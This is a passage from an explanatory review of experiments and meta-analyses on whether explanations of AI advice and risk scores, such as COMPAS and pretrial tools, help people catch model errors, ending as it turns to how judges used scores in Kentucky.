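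The explanation was an "anchor", an if-then rule whose conditions determine the model's prediction almost regardless of any other facts. For example, the rule might be that if a defendant is under 25 and has more than three prior offences, the model predicts reoffending. The researchers chose anchors because they are among the better methods for teaching people to predict what a model will do.

On the COMPAS cases, people working alone were right 63.7% of the time. The model was right about 69% of the time, but neither its prediction nor the explanation significantly changed people's accuracy. On the income cases, where the model was right about 84% of the time, people did better with the prediction than without help, whether or not they also saw the explanation. Adding the explanation to the prediction did not significantly improve their accuracy (p = 0.28). As Alufaisan and colleagues point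 out, an experiment without the prediction-only group would have made the explanation look useful.

People in this experiment followed the model's advice more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The explanation didn't significantly change how often they followed it in either case. On the COMPAS cases, ten of the 50 people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the model, compared with three of the 50 who also saw explanations. These numbers are so small that the difference could be due to chance.

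The experiment is too small to rule out a modest benefit from explanations. People's accuracy on the COMPAS cases had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so comparing two groups of 50 leaves a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points. A two-point improvement would probably not have been detectable.

### Is reoffending a fair test of explanations?

There isn't much room for improvement in this task. On Alufaisan and colleagues' COMPAS cases, a person who copied the model would have gained about five percentage points in accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021) reports a similar gap on COMPAS data, where people were 60.0% accurate and a model was 68.4% accurate. When the task was to identify someone's profession from a text, the gap was about 20 points. A score can help much more when the model is much more accurate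 than the person.

To predict better than the model, a person has to override its mistakes, and explanations may be especially poor at revealing them. Suppose two men are both 24, face a drug charge and have four prior arrests. Police later arrest only one of them again. A model that uses only those facts gives both men the same score, and any explanation based on those facts is also the same, so it can't help the judge work out which forecast is wrong. In the three-bathroom apartment example, by contrast, the model had a flaw that a careful reader could find in its weights.

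The judge could still tell the two men apart with information that the model lacks, for example if one has just started a steady job. Rudin argued for transparency because a judge who knows what is in the score can combine it properly with what isn't. The experiments hardly tested this, since participants had almost no information of their own to add. Green and Chen's profiles contained the model's five facts plus race and sex, and Alufaisan and colleagues used records with only a handful of facts in each.

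Defenders of transparency can therefore fairly say that these experiments did not test the situation in which it should help most. The results on longer descriptions weaken their case somewhat, since people made poor use of relevant facts about jobs, friends and drinking. But those people were not given a score, so they could not have used an explanation of it to see which facts it left out.

A better test would give participants a score, an explanation and one relevant fact outside the model, such as a hospital stay that caused a missed court date. If transparency works as Rudin expects, people who see the explanation should adjust the score more appropriately than people who see the score without it.

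The participants were also lay people. Fogliato and colleagues warn that the online workers in earlier experiments don't represent experts and only make predictions, while officials make decisions. Professional experience may not improve predictions much. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which algorithms predicted reoffending better than judges and correctional officers did. But the professionals in those studies worked unaided, so the studies don't show how professionals use an explanation.

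Judges also see the defendant in court, where they notice some things that help predict reoffending and others that don't. A short written profile leaves out most of both, so studies that use one could overstate how well lay people would predict in a courtroom, or understate how useful an explanation would be there. Court data can show how judges respond to scores in practice.

### Can an explanation make decisions fairer?

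The experiments so far used explanations meant to show why a model gave its prediction. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested a chart that instead warned people about racial bias in the model. It showed how biased the model was, in which direction, and how much each fact contributed. They asked 48 people to grant or deny parole to candidates based on the COMPAS data. To remove statistical differences between groups, the researchers gave the same criminal histories to men and women and to black and white candidates.

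Every participant made decisions without AI, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus the chart, in varying order. The researchers set the recommendations to be right exactly half the time, rather than taking them from a working model, and generated the bias charts with random numbers. This let them control what participants saw, but it meant that neither the recommendation nor the chart contained any information about who would reoffend.

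People predicted correctly 60.2% of the time without AI, 59.4% with its recommendations and 59.8% with the charts, and the differences were not significant. This is unsurprising, since the advice was no better than a coin flip. People also agreed with the AI about equally often with the charts (56.6%) and without them (58.9%).

These figures and the formula for joint accuracy show how often people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. Without the charts, they followed about 68% of the right recommendations and rejected about 51% of the wrong ones. With the charts, they followed about 66% and rejected about 53%. They became very slightly more sceptical of all advice, but the change in agreement could easily be due to chance.

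The paper's main claim is that the charts made decisions fairer. For each participant, the researchers calculated the absolute difference in accuracy between male and female candidates, and between black and white candidates. The average gap between the sexes fell from 24.5 points without AI to 17.2 with recommendations and 11.0 with the charts. The gap between races fell from 26.6 to 16.7 and then 11.1.

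Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, which makes measured bias hard to compare across the conditions. Without AI, each person judged only four men and four women. Someone with no bias might judge three of the men and two of the women correctly, which would count as a gap of 25 points. With the charts, each person judged 16 men and 16 women, so a difference of one correct answer is a gap of only about 6 points. Because the calculation ignores direction, chance gaps in favour of men and women add to the measured bias instead of cancelling out.

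The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If an unbiased person is right with probability p on each of n decisions, split equally between men and women, her average gap from chance alone is approximately

1.6 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The gap shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions, so twice as many decisions cut the gap to about 71% of its size, and four times as many cut it in half. The last column below gives the exact values for people who are right 60% of the time.

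| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Gap expected from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 26.7 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.0 | 11.1 | 13.7 |

Unbiased people would have produced gaps about as large as those Daish and colleagues measured, and the gaps would have fallen in much the same way. Most of the measured gaps are slightly smaller than chance predicts. This is plausible because some candidates are easier to judge than others, which makes answers less random than the simple calculation assumes. The measured gaps fall slightly more steeply than chance predicts, but with 48 participants that difference is well within sampling error.

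The paper's other measures of bias have the same weakness, and some are based on even fewer decisions. One compares how often people denied parole to black and white candidates who did not reoffend. Without AI, each participant judged two such candidates of each race.

Daish and colleagues anticipated this objection. Before the study, they simulated the design with synthetic data and found that the differing numbers of questions introduced no significant variability. They give no figures from the simulation, so it is hard to see how this finding fits with the calculation above. They ignored the direction of the gaps because, if some participants favour men and others favour women, an average that keeps the direction could be zero even though everyone is biased. That is a real problem, but their solution requires the same number of decisions in every condition.

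The paper also reports that the charts made decisions to deny parole more accurate. The share of denials that were correct averaged 45% without AI, 53% with recommendations and 63% with the charts. The 45% figure is strange, because half of the candidates reoffended and the 48 participants made about 231 correct decisions out of 384 without AI. Correct denials therefore outnumbered wrong ones by about 39, so well over half of all denials without AI must have been correct.

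An average of 45% is possible only if the researchers calculated rates for individuals or smaller groups and then averaged them. A rate based on one or two denials is unreliable, and someone who denies nobody parole has no rate. If the analysis counted people with no denials as zero, the average would be too low when people made 8 decisions and would rise as they made more, whether or not they saw a chart.

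The researchers could settle most of this with their existing data by drawing 8 balanced decisions at random from each participant's 16 and 32, recalculating the gaps, and repeating this many times. If the charts reduced bias, the gaps should still be smaller when every condition counts the same number of decisions.

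## What do the experiments show when taken together, and can they be trusted?

Several of the experiments on explanations were too small to detect a modest benefit, so their null results don't prove that explanations do nothing. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects because it pools the results of many experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the model did alone, and how well they did together.

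### Putting different experiments on one scale

Some experiments measure the percentage of correct answers and others measure errors in dollars or minutes. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore converted every result to Hedges' g. Leaving out a small correction for sample size,

g = (average with the model − average of the benchmark) / standard deviation of individual scores

By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment with COMPAS cases, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points, so a g of 0.5 there would be a difference in accuracy of about 4.5 points.

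The same improvement can produce a different g depending on how many cases each person judges, because scores differ between people partly by luck, and luck matters more in short experiments. If everyone had a 64% chance of getting each case right, the standard deviation of their scores would be about 12 percentage points after 15 cases and 7 after 50. A five-point improvement would then give a g of 0.4 in the shorter experiment and 0.7 in the longer one. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that some experiments used as few as 15 items and others as many as 500, and that they didn't account for this in their weighting. This variation makes the size of an average g hard to interpret, but it can't turn one experiment's gain into a loss.

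### Better than the person, or better than both?

People with a model did better than people alone (average g 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (average g −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). With a standard deviation of nine points, the gain is about six points and the loss is about two.

In one experiment in the sample, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% of the time with a model's help, while the model alone was right 73% of the time. The model helped them a lot, but they would have done better by always following it.

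The right benchmark depends on who can make the decision. A company that could let the model decide should compare a person using the model with the model alone. In court, the law usually requires a judge to decide, so the comparison with the person alone is more relevant. That result is also less secure, because Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that studies showing a gain over the person alone were more likely to be published. They found no such signs for the comparison with the better of the person and the model.

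The results also varied a lot around the averages. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the person and model together did better than either alone in 44% of the results. The average loss was largest in experiments from 2020 and 2021 and close to zero in those from 2022 and 2023. Tasks with a yes-or-no answer, the format of many reoffending experiments, had an average loss of 0.53.

### Why it matters who is stronger

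Much of this variation depended on whether the person or the model was better alone. The pair beat both when the person was better (average g = 0.46), but did worse than the model when the model was better (average g = −0.54).

The researchers who ran the hotel experiment also tested people on classifying birds, with a model that was again right 73% of the time. This time people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the model 90%. Even if people accepted every correct answer from the model, they must have been right on at least 63% of the birds it got wrong, since (0.90 − 0.73) / 0.27 = 0.63.

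Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the model. A simpler possibility is that people who are bad at the task know too little to correct the model. Someone who spots fake reviews 55% of the time, for example, is barely better than a coin flip. The meta-analysis can't separate these explanations.

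In reoffending experiments, the model is usually a little better than the participants. The pooled results therefore suggest that seeing its score should help participants somewhat but still leave them worse than the model, as happened in Green and Chen's first experiment.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experts and non-experts, with an average of −0.23 for both, so judges' training may not help them do better.

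### How much do explanations add?

Explanations made no significant difference in this analysis either. The average loss against the better of the two was 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without them. But this comparison is mostly between different experiments, and those with explanations may have used harder tasks or weaker models.

A better test compares people who saw advice with people in the same experiment who saw the same advice plus an explanation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled such comparisons from a handful of articles. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) did the same with three times as many. The two analyses share some experiments, so the newer one updates the older one but does not independently confirm it.

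| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explained advice compared with no help | Explained advice compared with advice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Almost all of the benefit comes from the advice. With a nine-point standard deviation, Haag's estimate for explanations is less than one percentage point.

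Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poorly documented random assignment or selective reporting. The average effect of explanations was 0.05 in the low-risk studies and 0.28 in the high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval that included zero. Haag also found no significant difference between types of explanation, such as lists of important features and examples of similar cases.

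The results for criminal justice are less encouraging. Schemmer and colleagues found that the average gain from explained advice, compared with no help, was 0.72 for text and 0.01 for tables of facts. Seven of the eight comparisons that used tables drew on data about reoffending or pretrial release, but all eight came from only two articles.

The largest drop in accuracy from adding explanations to advice was on Alufaisan and colleagues' COMPAS cases, where people were right 63.9% of the time with predictions alone and 60.0% with explanations as well. Schemmer and colleagues calculate that this difference is statistically significant, but they had to estimate many of the standard deviations in their analysis from charts. Alufaisan and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of an effect.

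### The same accuracy can hide different behaviour

These meta-analyses measure performance, which doesn't show whether people got better at rejecting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people tell right advice from wrong and follow only the right advice. In most of these studies, participants answered before they saw the advice, as in the third apartment experiment.

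When people record an answer before seeing the advice, researchers can calculate how often they switch from a wrong answer when the advice is right, and how often they keep a right answer when the advice is wrong.

Imagine that a person starts out wrong in ten cases where the model is right, and right in five cases where the model is wrong. Without an explanation, she switches to the model's answer in six of the ten cases and three of the five, so she gains six correct answers and loses three. With an explanation, she switches in eight of the ten and all of the five, so she gains eight and loses five. She ends up with three more correct answers either way, but with the explanation she no longer catches any of the model's mistakes.

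Results are not much more favourable when studies measure reliance directly. Raees and Papangelis review studies that tested various ways of improving reliance, including explanations. They count positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices.

### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think these results are too pessimistic because the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn. They re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that the typical study had a single session with no practice, a median of 30 cases and no outcome feedback, so participants never learned the right answers. If a model is right 80% of the time, it makes only about six mistakes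 in 30 cases. Even a participant who knew which six they were could hardly work out from them when the model's explanations are misleading.

Ten of the 74 papers gave outcome feedback in at least some conditions. Berger and colleagues compared these papers with the rest, measuring each pair of person and model against whichever of the two did better alone. In studies with explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than this benchmark (g = −0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). In studies with both, the pair seemed to do better (g = 0.30), but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

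Explanations may help once people can check them against outcomes. A judge who sees that a score depends heavily on one old conviction might learn from experience that such scores are often too high. If she never sees outcomes, she can judge the explanation only by intuition.

But none of the 74 papers randomly assigned some people to receive feedback and others not to. The studies that gave feedback also differed from the others in their tasks, participants and models, any of which could have produced the better results. Berger and colleagues list only four papers that combined feedback with explanations. One was Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, in which the explanations had no clear benefit.

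Another of the four, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, used product reviews and law school admission questions. Schemmer and colleagues report that people given explanations did better than both unaided people and the model, but no better than people who saw only the model's confidence. This counts as a success for explanations with feedback in the comparison across studies, although the experiment gives no reason to credit the explanations.

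Berger and colleagues tried to rule out such alternatives by adding the other study characteristics to their analysis one at a time. The positive association with feedback held each time, which is somewhat reassuring, but four papers are too few to separate feedback from their other unusual features. There is also an unexplained difference in the data, since Berger and colleagues count 172 results with explanations and Vaccaro and colleagues count 142.

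Green and Chen assigned feedback at random and found no benefit, but they didn't combine it with explanations. A proper test would randomly assign people to four groups (explanations, feedback, both, or neither) and give them enough cases to learn from.

### Could participants have known the best answer?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) raise another objection in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that an experiment can show that people used advice badly only if it gave them enough information for a perfectly rational participant to find the best answer. That participant would need to know how likely each outcome is, given the advice, and how the researchers will score her answers.

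In a hypothetical experiment, a model flags some defendants as likely to be rearrested, and participants use the flags to help predict who will be. The researchers tell participants that the model correctly classifies 80% of the people who are later rearrested and 80% of those who are not, but they don't say how common rearrest is.

If police rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants, the model correctly flags 400 and wrongly flags 100. A flag is then right 80% of the time, so the best prediction for a flagged defendant is rearrest. If police rearrest only 100 of the 1,000, the model correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 180. A flag is then right 31% of the time, so the best prediction is no rearrest. The participant sees the same flag in both situations, so even a perfect reasoner couldn't know which prediction to make.

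If rearrest is rare, a participant who ignores every flag could be right about 900 of the 1,000 defendants, whereas she would be right about 800 if she copied the model. Yet a researcher who counts case by case would record 80 instances of underreliance, because the participant rejected 80 correct flags.

How an experiment scores decisions also matters. If the researchers pay a flat fee and don't say which error is worse, two participants can respond differently to the same flag without either making a mistake. One may treat both errors equally and reject a flag with a 31% chance of being right, while another may think that missing a future arrest is three times as bad as a false alarm and accept it.

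Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI advice published between 2018 and 2021. Their test applied to 39, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. In 25 of the 39, the researchers scored answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay participants.

The experiments described earlier differ in how well they meet this standard. Green and Chen asked for a probability, showed some participants the model's own probability and paid everyone by a rule that rewards honest estimates. A participant who had reason to believe the model's percentages could have copied them. The apartment experiments meet the standard less well. Participants earned a flat fee, and they couldn't learn from ten ordinary practice apartments what a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms should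 cost, so they had to rely on what they already believed about housing.

This doesn't undermine the random comparison between visible and hidden weights. Hullman and colleagues accept that a well-designed randomised experiment can show that a change in presentation affected people's answers. They object to calling those answers biased or irrational when participants lacked the information to do better.

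Whether people reason badly or lack information may not matter much to a court choosing a tool, since a judge who reasons perfectly may still decide badly if she doesn't know how often a flag is right. But the difference affects the remedy. If people reason badly, they may need training or a different way of working with the model. If they lack information, telling them how often each score is followed by an arrest might be enough.

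### Which conclusions survive?

Neither objection changes the finding that explanations added little to advice in the experiments researchers ran. The upper end of Haag's interval is 0.16 standard deviations, or about one and a half percentage points if the standard deviation is nine points. That is an average, so some explanations may help more with some tasks. The objections also don't change the finding that people usually did worse than a stronger model, but that finding doesn't show that people reasoned badly.

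Broader claims are much less certain. The experiments don't show that people can't use explanations well, because most participants had little practice and often lacked information they needed. They also can't show what a judge would do after years with the same score. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 results came from laboratory or online experiments. It is reasonable to suspect that explanations work when combined with feedback, but this hasn't yet been established.

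Even if the hypothesis is right, courts are poorly suited to this kind of learning. Berger and colleagues note that people learn less from feedback that is late or noisy. A defendant may miss a hearing or be arrested months after release, and the judge who released him may never hear about it if another judge takes the case. Regular reports could reduce the delay, but they could cover only the people the judge released, because of the selective labels problem.

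## When does an explanation help a person reject wrong advice?

Explanations add little on average, but some may help people catch a model's mistakes while others make people miss them. Experiments have tested parts of several competing ideas about why so many explanations fail to help.

### Reasons for a wrong answer

An explanation gives reasons for whatever the model has chosen, so it may make right and wrong advice equally convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of this in an experiment with 1,626 people. Participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as people working alone (84% on the reviews and 65% on the LSAT), so that people wouldn't do better just by following more of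 its advice.

Everyone who had a model's help saw its answer and confidence level, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words that supported the model's answer. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote a short argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

Overall, people who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the model's confidence. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations raised people's accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

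Explanations don't always persuade people to accept wrong advice. When the model was wrong about a book review, people did about 5% better if they saw highlighted words than if they saw only the model's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were easy to spot. Participants learned the right answer after each case, so a few obvious mistakes may have taught them to be careful.

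The researchers also tried highlighting the best evidence for the opposite answer whenever the model was unsure. People agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, and they got no counter-evidence when the model was confident and wrong.

### A maze and a forecast

Fok and Weld, who had both worked on the experiment with the reviews, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it makes the answer easier to check (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023).

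Suppose a model predicts that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, a person can check this only by solving the maze. If the model also draws its route, she can check whether the route crosses a wall. Similarly, it is hard to tell at a glance whether 8,633 is prime, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and see that it isn't.

A route drawn through a maze lets a person check only that route. If the line crosses a wall, the route fails, but the maze may still have another way out. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one exit helps little, because the person still has to find routes to the other two.

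A judge can confirm every fact behind a forecast of rearrest and still not know whether the forecast is right. A wrong forecast may come with a plausible explanation, and a judge who rejects a forecast because its explanation looks odd may be rejecting a correct one.

On this account, an explanation can help a person check a model's answer without being faithful to the model, as Rudin wants explanations to be. A person can check a route through a maze even if the model found the exit another way. The PSA's points table is completely faithful, but it doesn't let anyone check whether the forecast is right. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may help people understand a model over time, but think they matter less for a single decision.

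Researchers reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments and judged that the explanation let people check the model's answer in only five. In all five, the person and the model together did better than either alone. In the other 24, the pair did so only three times, and in those experiments it also did so without explanations.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known. One of the five, a trivia experiment, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues had listed it among those in which the person and the model together did worse than the model alone, though they noted that the model's exact accuracy on the questions used was not reported. The list is a good reason to test the idea in new experiments.

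### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran such tests with real mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by getting it right. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated model, usually set to be right 80% of the time, suggested an exit. Some people saw only its answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the model was wrong, the route passed through a wall.

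The highlighted route reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference in mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. In a small maze, finding the exit is almost as easy as checking the route.

Some people saw the same route as a list of written steps, such as left, up and right. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw no explanation. Matching a long list of steps to a maze is hard, so the written route probably saved them little effort. This result also counts against the idea that any explanation makes advice more persuasive.

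In another version, the highlighted route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong answers each, but the result suggests that people will reject bad advice when the mistake is obvious.

People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If the model is wrong 20% of the time and checking always leads to the right answer, checking is worth 0.2 × 50 = 10 cents at the higher rate and 0.2 cents at the lower one. By the same arithmetic, people have less reason to check a more accurate model. If it is wrong only 2% of the time, checking is worth one cent even at the higher rate.

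Vasconcelos and colleagues made the explanations themselves, so every wrong answer came with a visible error, which real models don't provide. They warn that the results may not carry over to uncertain tasks or to high-stakes ones such as predicting reoffending.

### Getting people to look

People may also ignore an explanation they could check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated model identified that ingredient in three quarters of the meals and failed to recognise it in the rest. The explanation listed the ingredients the model had recognised, so a person could compare the list with the photograph and notice, for example, that the rice was missing.

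Some people saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. These steps were meant to make them think. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

| Meals | No model | Advice and explanation at once | Designs meant to make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
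| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the model was wrong, few people who were shown its advice right away found the right ingredient, even though the evidence was on the screen. The other designs helped considerably, but people using them still did much worse on these meals than people without a model.

The designs also did not raise overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, people using them were right on about 67% of the meals that the model got right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. The designs seem to have made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad. Buçinca and colleagues did not test the same designs without explanations, so the thinking time may have helped by itself. People also tended to give lower ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most.

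More recent work suggests that having people answer first doesn't make them read the explanation. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), analyses predictions by 283 people about whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave an answer, saw the model's answer with or without an explanation, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option in one explanation, and 87% of those shown that explanation didn't follow the instruction.

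Spillner and colleagues admit that they hid the instruction too well. It also appeared in the easiest case, where the model agreed with everyone's first answer. But in general, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the model agreed with them. If this is common, explanations will do little when the person and the model make the same mistake.

When the model's forecast differed from their own, written explanations persuaded many people to switch. Among people with no experience of AI, 77% switched when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong. These figures are imprecise because they come from an exploratory subgroup analysis. Still, the task resembles using a risk report, since it involves a forecast about people and the explanation listed the facts behind that forecast. People with AI experience were more sceptical, but they also rejected more good advice.

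Answering first may also have a drawback. The longer people had spent on their own answer, the less likely they were to change it when the model's answer was different.

In older experiments on choosing job candidates, explanations also did not protect people from bad advice (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024, *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*). The 1,403 participants were students and human resources employees, so the problem was not limited to anonymous online workers.

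### Factory workers and radiologists

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations comes from professionals doing familiar work. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to find faults in images of 200 circuit boards, and 113 radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw a model's score for each image. Some people, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the model had found signs of a fault or lesion.

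Both experiments measured balanced accuracy, which gives faulty and faultless items equal weight even though faults are rare. With heatmaps, it rose from 88.6% to 96.3% among the factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. Both groups scored slightly higher on average with heatmaps than the model did alone, and neither took longer.

The two groups improved for different reasons. Factory workers with heatmaps accepted more of the correct advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. Radiologists with heatmaps also accepted more of the correct advice (82%, compared with 72% without heatmaps), but rejected slightly less of the wrong advice. Senoner and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people do both, but only the factory workers improved at both.

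Even the factory result depends on very few mistakes. The model's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The reported percentages match workers without heatmaps rejecting wrong advice 95 times out of 110, and workers with heatmaps rejecting it 126 times out of 130. The factory result might have been different if the model had been wrong on five other boards.

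One possible reason for the difference is that the factory workers also had a picture of a faultless board, which they could compare with the highlighted area to see whether a part was missing. The radiologists had no picture of how the same patient's lungs should look, and a faint shadow can be ambiguous even to an expert. This fits Fok and Weld's account, but the experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody tested the workers without the reference picture.

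Other research on heatmaps is less encouraging. *How explainable AI affects human performance*, a review of 68 user studies, found that heatmaps can help but quite often have no effect or make people perform worse.

### Puzzles and arguments

The newest experiments show that whether an explanation helps can depend a lot on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) first gave 27 students visual patterns with a missing picture to work out. The students answered alone, again after seeing a model's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a text written by a language model.

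| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The model's answer made people more accurate but not more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but not more accurate. In a second experiment, 100 students again did much better with a model's answer than without one, and adding explanations made no significant difference.

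The researchers then gave 80 students ten LSAT questions, six of which ChatGPT-5 had answered correctly. Students who saw its answers and written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for students who saw only its answers and 60% for ChatGPT-5 alone.

Another group saw the model's answers with the short arguments that Bansal and colleagues had written for their own experiment. These students were right 55.5% of the time, significantly less often than those who read ChatGPT-5's explanations. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that Bansal's team wrote an argument for every option, while a model that has made a mistake may leave a visible gap in its reasoning.

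Most of the improvement with ChatGPT-5's explanations came from students accepting more right answers. They accepted 89.2% of right answers with the explanations and 62.5% without. Because 60% of the answers were right, this accounts for 16 of the 24 points (0.6 × 26.7 = 16). The other eight came from correcting more wrong answers. Students still missed over half of the wrong answers, perhaps partly because fluent text can make a mistake sound convincing.

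The size of these effects is uncertain because each group had only 20 students and the model made only four mistakes. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for the correction of mistakes. One of the two is probably a copying error, so the strength of the evidence on mistakes is unclear.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are also written. A student can compare each step of an argument with the question. To use a written explanation of a visual puzzle, she must first translate it into shapes, much like the people who had to match written steps to a maze. But the experiments also used different models, so the format may not be why their results differed.

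The next table compares four tasks in which researchers measured how often people corrected wrong advice. One is the email task from Bogani and colleagues, where the explanation listed features such as time pressure.

| Task | What people could compare the explanation with | Mistakes corrected without explanation | Mistakes corrected with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | A picture of a faultless board | 86% | 97% |
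| Fraudulent emails | The text of the email | 55% | 68% |
| LSAT questions | The text of the question | 28% | 48% |
| Chest X-rays | The X-ray, with no healthy picture of the same lungs | 58% | 51% |

In the three tasks where explanations helped, they pointed to something the person could check immediately. The meal experiment shows that this isn't enough if people don't look, and the small mazes show that an explanation adds little when the task is already easy. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, especially when they are compared after the results are known. But the pattern fits the maze experiments, where researchers varied how easy the explanation was to check.

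### What can a judge check on a risk report?

Suppose a report lists a pending charge for the 22-year-old shoplifter, but the court dismissed that charge last week. The judge can look up the charge and see that it wrongly added three of the seven points in his new-arrest score. A score that hid its inputs would give her no reason to check.

However, checking entries can correct only a limited number of scores. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, as in Rudin's example, about nine in every 100 nine-factor reports contain a mistake. A judge who caught every mistake could correct at most those nine scores, and some corrections would not change the recommendation.

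She would also have to check nine entries on every report to find a mistake in about one report in eleven. A judge with a long list of hearings might reasonably decide this isn't worth her time. Software could compare the entries with court records and mark any conflicts. The marks would direct her to the mistake, as the blue line did in the maze and the red warning did in the apartment experiment.

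When the score leaves out a fact, such as the hospital stay that caused last year's missed hearing, the judge can confirm the stay but can't check how many points the missed hearing should have added. People who miss a hearing for medical reasons may be no more likely than anyone else to miss the next one, or their illness may make them more likely to miss it. The points table doesn't show which is true, so removing all the points for the missed hearing could make the score less accurate.

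Fok and Weld suggest judging a person's reliance on advice by whether she followed the source more likely to be right, given what she knew at the time. Experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it often gets snow wrong, without having to prove that it is wrong about the picture they are taking. A judge could override a risk score in the same way if she knew for which kinds of defendants it is often wrong. She would need feedback on outcomes to learn that.

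## Does giving judges a risk score change what they decide?

Judges may have several reasons to ignore a risk score, while participants in a laboratory experiment have few. Many judges have set bail or passed sentence for years without a score, they can lose their jobs if a defendant they release commits a crime, and predicting crime is only part of their work. Studies from Kentucky, Virginia and Pennsylvania show how much scores changed judges' decisions.

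All three states used simple point systems that a person could add up by hand, but judges often saw much less than the points. Judges in Kentucky heard a risk level over the phone, those in Virginia got a worksheet with a tick box on the cover, and those in Pennsylvania got a few words that didn't mention risk. No state compared judges who saw how the score was calculated with judges who didn't, so these studies show what a court does with a transparent model's output but can't isolate the effect of transparency.

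### Kentucky's phone calls

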